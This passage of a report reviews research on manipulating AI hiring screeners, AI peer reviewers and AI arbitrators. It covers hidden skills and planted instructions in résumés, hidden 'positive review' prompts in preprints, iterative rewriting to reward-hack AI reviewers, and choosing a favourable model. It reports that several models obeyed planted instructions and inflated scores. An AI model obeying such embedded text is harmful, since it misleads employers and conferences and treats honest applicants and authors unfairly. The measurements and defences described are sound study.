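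Neither the résumé experiment nor the cover-letter study observed an employer's decisions. In the cover-letter study, researchers matched real CVs with real advertisements for jobs the candidates had not applied for. Data from working job markets show that AI writing affects hiring, but they don't show that self-preference plays a part. Xu, Li and Jiang cite research by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which algorithmic help with writing résumés led to more hires. Pagan and colleagues cite an analysis of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, which found that widespread AI use makes written applications less informative and causes high-ability workers to be hired 19% less often. Better wording could explain the first result, and the loss of a useful signal could explain the second, even if the screener had no preference for its own text.

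An employer could test for self-preference by running last year's applications through another company's model and comparing the new shortlist with the original. If the candidates who appeared only on the original shortlist had mostly written their résumés with the model that first screened them, those résumés had probably benefited from the match. But the employer would need to know which tools the applicants had used, and few applicants would have a reason to say.

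## Hidden text in résumés

Some applicants add text to their résumés that does not show on the page. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary résumé, but the software that extracts text for the screening model also picks up the hidden text. Applicants who match the screener's writing style, by contrast, change only text that a recruiter can also read.

Hiding text in résumés predates language models by decades. HCM Technology Report traces the practice to the first popular job boards, when applicants hid keywords for search software to find. An executive at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup guessed that hidden keywords might explain 10% or 15% of the variation between accepted and rejected résumés, according to Fortune (2024).

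### How common it is

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, a USENIX Security paper by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells hiring software. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants with jobs and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several applicant tracking systems, the databases where employers store applications, and go back to July 2019.

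The detector first looks for text that software can extract but a person could hardly see. A language model then classifies each suspicious excerpt as a deliberate attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the total: 993 in the first set (1.19%) and 1,037 in the second (0.91%).

The researchers checked a sample by hand and estimated that 86.1% of the résumés the detector flagged contained a hidden manipulation. Most of the false alarms were decorative text, odd headers or fragments of watermarks. The sample came only from the newer set, so the rate for the older résumés is unknown. If the rate was the same, about 1,750 of the 2,030 cases were genuine.

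Zhang and colleagues consider 1% a lower bound, because the detector may also miss cases. They read 100 résumés that this detector and a second one had both passed, and found no hidden text. This is some evidence that the detectors miss few cases, but it is weak. If the detectors had missed hidden text in 1% of the résumés they passed, the true rate would be about twice the estimate, yet a sample of 100 would still contain no missed cases more than a third of the time.

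Companies' estimates of how many résumés contain hidden text vary. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, cites 1% from the hiring platform Greenhouse and roughly 10% from ManpowerGroup. ManpowerGroup's figure covers only résumés scanned with its new AI system, and its head of data science told The Independent that the overall share was probably in single digits. In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 41% of US job seekers admitted to using planted instructions or hidden text. This figure is higher partly because the survey counted people rather than résumés. An applicant who tried the trick in one of fifty applications would be included in the 41%, but only one of their fifty résumés would count toward the companies' estimates.

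### A rise, then a fall

The abstract of the hireEZ study states that hidden text became noticeably more common over the past one to two years, and Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, told readers that the trend was spreading rapidly. The detailed results are less dramatic. In the tracking systems, the share changed as follows:

| Period | Share of résumés flagged |
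|---|---|
| Late 2019 to late 2023 | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| 2024 | about 1.2% |
| Second half of 2025 | 0.67% |

The share in the newer set also fell, from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. So hidden text became more common in 2024, but by the end of 2025 the longer series was back within its old range. The estimated number of flagged résumés in the newer set kept growing because total résumés grew faster than the share fell. That means more work for recruiters, but it doesn't show that applicants were becoming more inclined to cheat.

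The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of being caught caused the fall. They did not test either explanation.

### Planted instructions and planted data

Some hidden text contains planted instructions to the screening model, like those some scientists have hidden in manuscripts. Other hidden text contains planted data, which looks like ordinary résumé content, such as a list of skills, a job, a certificate or requirements copied from the job advertisement. This data may be false, or it may repeat something true in the employer's words.

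Zhang and colleagues call both planted instructions and planted data prompt injection, although planted data doesn't instruct the model to do anything. If it works, it does so because the model or an older keyword search treats it as evidence. Planted data made up 90.5% of the cases in the newer set and 95.7% in the tracking systems, and lists of skills were the most common type. Planted instructions therefore appeared in only about 140 of the 196,682 résumés, or one in 1,400. Headlines about hidden "prompts" in 1% of résumés overstate how many applicants were trying to instruct a language model.

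One likely reason applicants prefer hiding skills to hiding instructions is that many hiring systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then compare those fields with the job requirements. An instruction fits none of the fields and may be discarded, while a skill ends up where the system looks for it. Habit may matter too, since applicants were already hiding skills and experience in 2019, before screening with language models was common.

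Recruiters and applicants interviewed for the New York Times report said that planted instructions became much more common in 2025, but the overall share of hidden text fell that year. Both could be true, because instructions may have spread while the older trick declined. Instructions made up 9.5% of the cases in the newer set and 4.3% in the set that goes back to 2019.

### What applicants needed to know

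An applicant who hides a list of skills only needs to believe that software looks for skills. Zhang and colleagues assume that applicants know employers use automated screening but can't see or query the system. Nobody asked the applicants, but the hidden text is consistent with this assumption. The study found none of the near-gibberish strings that security researchers can calculate to steer a particular model. Every planted instruction was in readable language that someone could have written without knowing which model would receive it.

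Published measurements of the screeners' biases can't have contributed much. The cases from 2019 to 2022 predate nearly all such research on language models, and the experiments described below were published as data collection was ending or after it had ended. General news that language models follow planted instructions may have encouraged some of the applicants in 2024, but the study cannot separate the effect of this news from that of rumour.

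Social media seems to have mattered more. The Star describes job hunters sharing the trick on TikTok and Reddit. Tom Oliver, a 23-year-old applicant in Britain, saw it on TikTok in July 2025 and added it to his résumé immediately. Another applicant asked ChatGPT to write the hidden text for her.

### Whether the text helps

The hireEZ study can't show whether the hidden text helped anyone. The data did not include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test manipulations on live systems because doing so might have harmed real applicants.

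The applicant who used ChatGPT told the New York Times that about 60 applications with her normal résumé had brought one interview, while about 30 with planted instructions brought six. The difference is large, but she may have applied for different jobs or at a better time of year, and people who got nothing from the trick have less reason to talk to a reporter. Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* said that such tactics do not influence hiring software, but they would not necessarily know about cases they had failed to detect.

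A controlled test produced more mixed results. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate 150 pairs of LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then planted text in the profiles and counted how often the rating rose. The planted text included keywords, invented experience, instructions and false notices that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. The table gives the success rates for some of the models.

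| Screener | Keywords | Invented experience | Instructions | False notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 29% | 39% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 40% | 13% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 9% | 17% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 94% | 97% | 92% | 96% |

Keywords, the closest match to what most real applicants hid, were the weakest method with most models. Older software that counts matching words may still reward them, but this experiment could not show that. An employer's settings can also matter a lot. In the last two rows, the same model was far harder to manipulate when it reasoned at length before answering.

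Three people with experience hiring for software jobs also rated some of the pairs. All three considered 19 of them unsuitable, and the models also rated these unsuitable about 95% of the time when there was no planted text. When text was planted, the models raised the rating in 42% of cases on average.

### One manipulator among ten

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far an applicant moved up a ranking, because a better rating gives an applicant little advantage if every other applicant gets one too. They gave GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 pools of ten invented résumés for an IT support job and added a sentence of self-promotion, with no new qualifications, to one résumé in each pool. The sentence either praised the applicant (descriptive text) or told the model to rank her above the others (an instruction).

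In some pools, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In others, half had ten years and half had five. The table gives the average number of places gained over 100 rounds.

| Who added the sentence | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A more experienced candidate in a mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
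| A less experienced candidate in a mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Ten equal candidates start in place 5.5 on average, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. A gain of 4.2 means DeepSeek nearly always moved the manipulated résumé to the top or close to it. Praise rarely worked on GPT-4o-mini, raising the résumé in only 7.4% of rounds. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average gain of 0.6 places, because the typical success would have to lift the résumé from near last place to near first. Instructions raised the résumé in 59.7% of rounds.

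In the mixed pools, the less experienced candidates had more room to rise than the more experienced ones. When one of them gave DeepSeek an instruction, her résumé rose in 93.2% of rounds, by an average of 6.5 places. If DeepSeek would otherwise have ranked the more experienced candidates first to fifth, she would have moved from eighth place on average to between first and second.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that manipulation is weaker on average when candidates differ in quality, and that a weaker candidate can occasionally outrank a stronger one. This is a fair summary of the results for praise, which lifted a less experienced candidate in 41% of rounds with DeepSeek and 7% with GPT-4o-mini, but it understates the effect of an instruction on DeepSeek. However, even the less experienced candidates met the job's minimum requirement, so the experiment does not show an unqualified person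 reaching the top.

Here too, it would help an applicant to know the screener's name, since praising herself would have been almost pointless with GPT-4o-mini.

### Why the gain collapses

The researchers then added the same sentence to several résumés in each pool. Among equal candidates, DeepSeek's average gain shrank steadily as more résumés contained the sentence, and approached zero once about 80% did. GPT-4o-mini's response to instructions followed the same pattern.

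Hidden text helps each applicant less as more applicants use it. Suppose a simplified screener ranks ten equal candidates and always puts those who use hidden text ahead of those who don't. If only one candidate uses it, that candidate takes first place. If eight use it, they share the first eight places and average 4.5, only one place better than the 5.5 they would average if nobody used it.

| Manipulators out of ten | Average gain for each manipulator | Average loss for each abstainer |
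|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 places | 0.5 places |
| 5 | 2.5 places | 2.5 places |
| 8 | 1.0 place | 4.0 places |
| 9 | 0.5 places | 4.5 places |
| 10 | none | no abstainers left |

As more applicants hide text in their résumés, those who do it gain less and those who don't lose more, because more manipulators are pushing down fewer honest applicants. When only one honest applicant is left, that applicant always ranks tenth.

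The incentive to cheat does not shrink either as more applicants manipulate their résumés. The gains in the table and the experiment are measured against a ranking in which nobody manipulates, but an applicant has to take the others' behaviour as given. If eight others manipulate and she abstains, she will finish ninth or tenth. If she joins them, she will finish fifth on average, a gain of 4.5 places, which is exactly what the first person to try the trick gains. As with Ana and Ben, the advantages cancel out only when everyone takes part.

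The real models were less predictable than this screener. Baxi and colleagues describe the gain with DeepSeek as close to zero at about eight manipulators, compared with one place in the table, so the model may have favoured the sentence less consistently once most résumés contained it. They did not measure what happened to the abstainers. But every place one candidate gains, another must lose, so the abstainers are unharmed on average only if the manipulators' average gain is zero. With eight manipulators, an average gain of a quarter of a place would lower the two abstainers by an average of one place each.

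In real hiring, far too few applicants hide text for competition among them to solve the problem. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, about nine out of ten pools of ten applicants contain no manipulator, and most of the others contain just one. The hidden sentence helped an applicant most when no one else in the pool used one.

### Comparing the visible page with the extracted text

General-purpose detectors for prompt injection examine only the text, and most hidden text in résumés reads like ordinary résumé content. Zhang and colleagues tested three such detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden manipulations. Two detectors found only 5% and 7% of the manipulations. The third found 87%, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct.

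A more promising approach is to check whether a person could see the text. The team's second detector, which hireEZ now uses alongside the first, turns each page into an image. A model that can read images then looks for passages that are in the text extracted from the file but missing from the image. This detector's precision was 92.7%, compared with 86.1% for the first, but it flagged fewer résumés, sometimes claimed that visible text was hidden, and timed out on some long files. It also cost about 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with a hundredth of a cent for the first.

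Applicants can reword a planted instruction to get past a filter for certain phrases, but rewording doesn't disguise that the text is hidden. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, calls this the concealment dilemma. Text that is visible enough to escape a check for hidden text is also visible to a recruiter. In a test on 104 synthetic documents, the four manipulations that his detector missed were all visible. An employer could therefore announce such a check without making it much less effective, and the announcement might deter some applicants.

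How an employer handles a flagged résumé matters as much as the detector. Natalie Park, a recruiter quoted by The Star, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidates responsible. If an employer automatically rejected everyone flagged by hireEZ's first detector, about one in seven of those rejected would have done nothing wrong. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead. An employer could also extract only the visible text and judge the applicant on that, which removes the hidden text's influence without accusing anyone.

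### Keeping the résumé apart from the instructions

Separation means marking where the résumé begins and ends and telling the model to assess everything inside as evidence and not to follow any instructions it contains. The software also has to stop applicants from imitating the markers.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested this on four language models. Clear separation and explicit rules about who may change the screening criteria reduced compliance with requests planted in résumés from about 96% to below 6%, though the protection varied between models. Planted text could also distort a model's stated reasons or its assessment of particular qualifications without changing the final decision, so an employer who checks only the decisions may miss these distortions.

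The rules must still let the employer make exceptions. A human-resources manager, for example, may be allowed to waive a requirement that an ordinary recruiter cannot. Roy and colleagues therefore had the software give the model each user's permissions, instead of training it to refuse every unusual request. The model had complied with about 65% of unauthorised requests from staff, and this fell to 1%.

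*ResumeShield* reports a more impressive result, but in a simulated screener. Filters alone left 16.7% of the manipulations effective, while separation alone stopped them all. The simulation was programmed to obey instructions outside the marked area and ignore those inside it, so separation was almost certain to work. Barach acknowledges that a real model would respect the boundary less reliably.

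Defences can also hurt honest applicants. When Mu and colleagues added a rule telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat, the share of unmanipulated applications it accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%. Training a model to recognise foreign instructions reduced the share to 35.9%, and using both methods reduced it to 26.8%. The combination gave the best protection against planted text, but it accepted over 40% fewer honest applicants than the model did with no defence.

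Separating instructions from data does little against planted data, which makes up most of the real cases, because a model that correctly treats the whole résumé as evidence will still count a hidden list of skills. The employer has to remove the hidden text before the model reads it. If the applicant moves a false claim onto the visible page, neither defence will help, and someone has to check whether the claim is true.

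## Scientific papers written for AI reviewers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) identified 17 preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review) that contained hidden text asking AI tools for favourable reviews. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science.

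These authors hid instructions, whereas job applicants who hide text mostly hide lists of skills. Lin ran similar searches for *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) and found 18 such papers. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three a request to recommend acceptance, and two both. The other three contained detailed instructions for the review, with impressive strengths to emphasise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found no cases on four preprint sites that serve other fields, and none in published papers. The searches could only find text that authors had left in a public copy, so the real number may be much higher.

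### A copied sentence

Many of the hidden texts were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another or from a common source. Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review System* quotes a *Nature* report that points to a likely source, a November 2024 post on X by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia. Lorraine compared ChatGPT's reviews of a paper with and without one extra line. Eight of the 18 papers Lin studied contain that line word for word. Six of the 18 first went online before the post, but Lin found the hidden text in revised versions of all six, so their authors could have added it after the post.

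The influence of publication is easier to trace here than in the résumé cases because the wording in the papers matches the published wording. The authors had a ready-made sentence and a demonstration that it had worked once, on one chatbot, so they didn't need to probe any models themselves. They did not know which model a reviewer might use, or whether any reviewer would use one.

### Was it a trap?

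An associate professor at KAIST who had co-written one of the papers called the hidden text inappropriate and said the authors would withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning. KAIST said it had not known about the practice and would write guidelines. According to The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*, the Stevens Institute of Technology began reviewing a case under its own policies. A professor at Dalhousie University who had co-written two of the papers said another author had inserted the text without his knowledge.

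A professor at Waseda defended the practice to Nikkei Asia as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, and text that only a machine would read could in principle expose those who break the rule.

A trap for reviewers who use AI has to produce a result that the author can recognise. Lin's example of an honest trap is an instruction to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. A favourable review exposes nobody, since the author can't tell whether the reviewer used a model or liked the paper. All 18 hidden texts asked for something that would benefit the author, and one was 186 words long, far more than a trap would need. The texts also couldn't deter reviewers from using AI, because reviewers didn't know about them.

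ICML's organisers rejected the defence as well. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), they called such text scientific misconduct even though they had forbidden reviewers to use language models, and compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. They accepted hidden text meant only to detect AI use. Lin prefers the milder label "questionable research practice", partly because the copied wording suggests that some authors hadn't thought hard about what they were doing.

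### Conferences plant their own text

For its 2026 conference, ICML let reviewers and authors state which of two policies they wanted. Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish their prose, but not to list strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers.

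*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then hid their own instruction in every submitted paper, telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. A program drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A reviewer who used both phrases had almost certainly pasted in a model's output, and a person checked every flagged review.

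The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. ICML deleted the reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of those reviewers were reviewing in return for having their own work considered. The method was public for almost the entire review period, so the reviewers it caught had evidently either not heard of it or not acted on what they heard. It is not known how many more a secret trap would have caught, and the organisers admit that the method catches only careless copying.

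Most rule-breaking probably went undetected. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites ICML's randomised comparison of the two policies, in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using a model. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. If a paper had three reviewers under the ban, and each had a 22.5% chance of using a model, the chance that at least one did would be about 53%. A reviewer who uses a model for one step may not let it choose the score, but a dishonest author clearly still has model-assisted reviews to target under a ban.

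NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, forbids reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots and also planted text in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, noticed the text in a paper he was reviewing, blamed the authors and moved to reject it. He changed his mind when he found similar text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who asked that they should not penalise the authors, but said that discussing the method in detail would weaken it. Announcing beforehand that every paper contained such text would have avoided the confusion, and ICML's experience suggests that the trap would still have caught people.

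Other venues allow AI with restrictions. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help, but reviewers must disclose it and submit the assessment they wrote themselves, along with their exchanges with the model. Lin reports that 46% of the 100 leading medical journals prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. NeurIPS is running an experiment in which consenting reviewers work either unaided or with a built-in assistant, and senior reviewers judge the results without knowing which reviews were assisted.

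### The official AI reviewer at AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has used AI reviewers most extensively. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and people made every decision.

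AAAI released information about the system in stages. Its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) stated that the model came from OpenAI and described what the system would check, but did not name the model. Authors could not try the system on their papers before submitting. Biswas and colleagues later identified the model as GPT-5 and summarised the purpose of each prompt, but withheld the exact wording to make it harder for authors to tailor papers to the prompts or plant text in future rounds.

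In a survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated them better than human reviews at finding technical errors, but most often criticised them for judging novelty and significance poorly. Both views got some support from a separate test, in which researchers inserted 783 errors into published papers. The system found 76% of the errors affecting correctness but only 45% of those affecting significance. A reviewer that can't judge a result's importance may have to rely on the authors' claims about it, which would make those claims the easiest part of a paper to game.

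An author who fooled AAAI's AI reviewer might still gain little. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. For the 2027 conference, AAAI shows reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own. It also lists planting instructions for its system as an ethics violation, with penalties from rejection to a multi-year ban.

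### Whether planted text works

Early experiments with planted instructions found very different effects, partly because the AI reviewers already gave high ratings without them. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, studied 1,000 reviews that a range of models wrote of papers from ICLR 2024. Simple planted instructions raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100%, but many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without them. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested hidden text from a real preprint on GPT-4o and found no demonstrable effect. The model already rated the papers very highly, and it still listed weaknesses when the text instructed it not to. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), planted text in 1,441 papers raised the average rating by about 0.35 points, to 7.21.

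Weaker papers have more room for their scores to rise. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) concentrated on NeurIPS and ICLR papers that an AI reviewer had originally scored below 8. Planted text greatly inflated the scores given by several models, though not all. With the most effective variant, 91% of the papers received a higher score and 87% reached at least 8. The reviews also contained fewer criticisms, so planted text could be useful even against a system like AAAI's that gives no score. *Are We There Yet?* (2024), an earlier experiment that Lin cites, raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99.

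In Lin's tests, hidden text made no difference when the user had explicitly asked the model for critical comments.

Resistance to hidden instructions seems to depend on the model, and newer models are not immune. According to the German medical site DocCheck, only ChatGPT obeyed the hidden text in tests, while Claude and Gemini ignored it. But when ICML's organisers tried their trap on the leading models shortly before the 2026 submission deadline, most followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This shows that models still followed instructions in the papers they read, but not that they would inflate a score on request, because the instruction was a harmless one to include two odd phrases, and a model might do that without praising a bad paper.

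### Rewriting the paper instead

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer with visible text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of a paper. They tried rewording the original abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. For each approach, a program usually produced 20 versions over five rounds. An AI reviewer scored every version six times, and the program kept the best.

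The main test used 80 papers that two conferences had rejected. The best of the three approaches raised the score by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of them. Three attempts at the usual 5% threshold would produce such a rise by luck in at most about 15% of papers, so most of the effect is real. Among the successes, the average gain on a ten-point scale was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages exclude the papers for which the method failed, so the typical author would gain less.

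New abstracts based on a summary of the paper scored higher than exaggerated ones with both reviewers, and clearly higher with GPT 5.4 Mini. The improved abstracts could also raise scores from other models, or from the same model with different instructions. By contrast, the chatbot answers that Yang, Hooi and colleagues tailored to one judge seldom worked on another. Knowing which model is the judge may therefore matter less to a scientist than to a developer trying to climb a ranking.

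In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) revised whole papers without changing the data, figures, equations or proofs. In each of up to eight rounds, their program read the AI reviewer's comments, chose a change in presentation and kept it only if the next reviews were more favourable. With Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini as reviewers, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

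Ordinary polishing helped much less than changing how the reviewer understood the paper, for example by comparing it with different earlier work or expanding the discussion. Drawing attention to strengths reliably helped, but trying to argue away weaknesses often backfired. The reviewers also tended to treat a limitation as solved when the paper only discussed it. Even an author who can't query the reviewer can use these findings, because they describe general habits rather than one successful wording.

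Both methods need repeated access to an AI reviewer. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) tested something a busy author might be more likely to do: ask a chatbot for a single rewrite. It used 60 papers from ICLR 2026, four different rewrite requests, two models to rewrite the papers and three to review them. Every reviewer raised more scores than it lowered. The GPT reviewers rewarded the rewrites more than Claude did, which could be self-preference because GPT models wrote all the rewrites. But the study had no rewrites by Claude for comparison, so the GPT reviewers may instead respond more strongly to any rewriting.

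Revising in response to AI reviews gave smaller gains in *LLM-REVal* (2025). The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 papers written by people, and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 written by language models. In *Review Arcade*, revising this way lowered the scores of about a fifth of the papers.

As with essays, not all of this is gaming, because a clearer abstract or a fuller discussion can make a paper better. Li and colleagues assume that a paper's merit stays the same when only its abstract changes. That is reasonable for the experiments and results, but less so for how well the paper communicates them. The case for calling it gaming is strongest when a rewritten abstract raises a paper's soundness score, as Li and colleagues found theirs did, because a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder.

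Conferences could not easily forbid such changes, because they look like normal editing. A new abstract takes about five minutes to produce and costs about a dollar. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) uses controlled rewriting to measure how rhetoric affects AI reviewers, and warns that authors could use similar procedures to tailor their papers.

### Practising on an AI reviewer

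An author who can run an AI reviewer on her draft is like a pupil who has her teacher's grader at home, and some conferences now provide such a reviewer. In 2026 NeurIPS gave authors free access to Google's Paper Assistant Tool in the week before the abstract deadline. Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* that each author could submit one paper, and each paper could be run only once. Reviewers never see the feedback, and the conference does not use the tool in its own reviewing. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* mentions a similar offer of AI feedback to authors at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

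The best argument for such tools is that they find mistakes while authors can still correct them. After an earlier trial at ICML, 35.4% of the responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments. A paper with a repaired proof deserves a better review from any reviewer. Free access also helps authors without experienced colleagues to read their drafts. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* adds that authors can check their own work without breaching anyone's confidentiality, whereas a reviewer who uploads a paper may breach the authors' confidentiality.

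Some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that authors would cater to AI preferences at the expense of the science. *Review Arcade* makes the same point with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. If thousands of authors take advice from one model, their papers may also start to resemble one another, and an unusual paper may lose what made it interesting if its author follows advice from a model that misunderstood it. Optimising an abstract costs only a dollar a paper, so nearly anyone can afford it, and authors whose scruples stop them from doing it could fall behind.

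Which argument is stronger depends on how the tool works. Li's method needed about 120 AI reviews to optimise one abstract, so an author limited to a single run cannot use it, though she can still fix the errors the tool finds. She also gains less by writing to please the tool if it is kept out of the official review. Unlimited access to the conference's actual AI reviewer, with scores, would reward the repeated small adjustments that raised scores in the experiments. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* therefore recommends that a journal using AI keep its model and prompt under its own control.

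These limits apply only to the official tool. An author can ask an ordinary chatbot for as many reviews as she likes, and this may help her even at a conference that bans AI reviewing, if a reviewer secretly uses a similar chatbot.

NeurIPS plans to survey the authors who used Google's tool, but authors can't easily tell whether the advice improved their research or only made it more appealing to a model. The organisers could find out by asking experts to compare drafts from before and after the feedback, without telling them which is which.

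## Choosing the model that gives the wanted answer

A user can leave a submission unchanged and switch to a language model more likely to favor it, much as a litigant forum shops for a friendly court.

In some settings, the person who wants a particular answer can also choose the model. Job applicants and paper authors can't do this, because employers and conferences choose the models and they can only adapt. But a company may name a model in its customer contracts, a social media user can check a post with whichever chatbot she likes, and a researcher decides which model labels her data.

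### Ninety-nine complaints about a cryptocurrency exchange

Lemon, a cryptocurrency exchange in Latin America, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, a service that settles disputes through randomly selected panels of online jurors. The complaints involve problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean of Kleros gave 99 of these cases to language models, along with the decision rules the human jurors had used. They report the results in *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

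| Model | Wins for the customer | Wins for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The two versions of Claude agreed on 88 cases. In the other 11, the newer version sided with Lemon ten times and with the customer once. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 85 times, so the newer version probably favours the company more than the older one does.

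One of the ten cases concerned a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon had produced no evidence that the customer authorised the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove her case and had not done so. A human arbitrator might take either position. Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the human jurors' decisions, but that does not prove the stricter models were wrong.

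The update from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 nearly erased the difference between the two developers' models. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer in 11 more cases than ChatGPT 5.5, but Opus 4.8 did so in only two more. A consumer group that had fought for a clause naming Claude would have lost most of that advantage when Opus 4.8 came out.

### Who writes the clause

A company normally writes the dispute clause in its terms of service, and customers accept it with the rest of the terms. The Wolters Kluwer article points out that a company that knows a model tends to rule in its favour has a strong incentive to name that model in the clause, and that consumer groups have good reason to object.

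The company can also discover a model's leaning more easily than the customer can. It can run the files of its old disputes through several models before it writes the clause, much as the Kleros team did. A customer with one $60 complaint has no such files and little reason to test chatbots. Publishing the models' leanings therefore tells the company little that it could not find out itself, but may give a consumer group its only evidence. Parties to ordinary arbitrations already study the past decisions of possible arbitrators. France bans this kind of profiling for its judges, but anyone can profile a model by running the same hundred cases through it again.

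A clause that names only "Claude" does not settle which version will decide, so its effect may change with each release. If the clause names an exact version, the developer may withdraw that version before a dispute arises. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which tested models as legal judges, had to replace Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro in its follow-up experiments because the older model was no longer available.

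The Kleros team suggests borrowing safeguards from human arbitration. Institutions could keep lists of approved models, record which model and version decided each case, and let parties challenge a model with a known leaning. The team's preferred remedy is a panel of several models, perhaps dozens, which is practical because models cost much less than human arbitrators. They compare it to the courts of ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot heard a case and were harder to manipulate than a single judge. Kleros's own business relies on randomly selected juries, so the team is not neutral on this point.

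### Judges who follow the better advocate

A model can also favour one party without being biased towards landlords, companies or any other kind of party. Suttle and Lillis measured how much a model's verdict depends on who argues the case. They used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed, so either result was legally defensible. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides. Each model acting as judge then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and named the winner.

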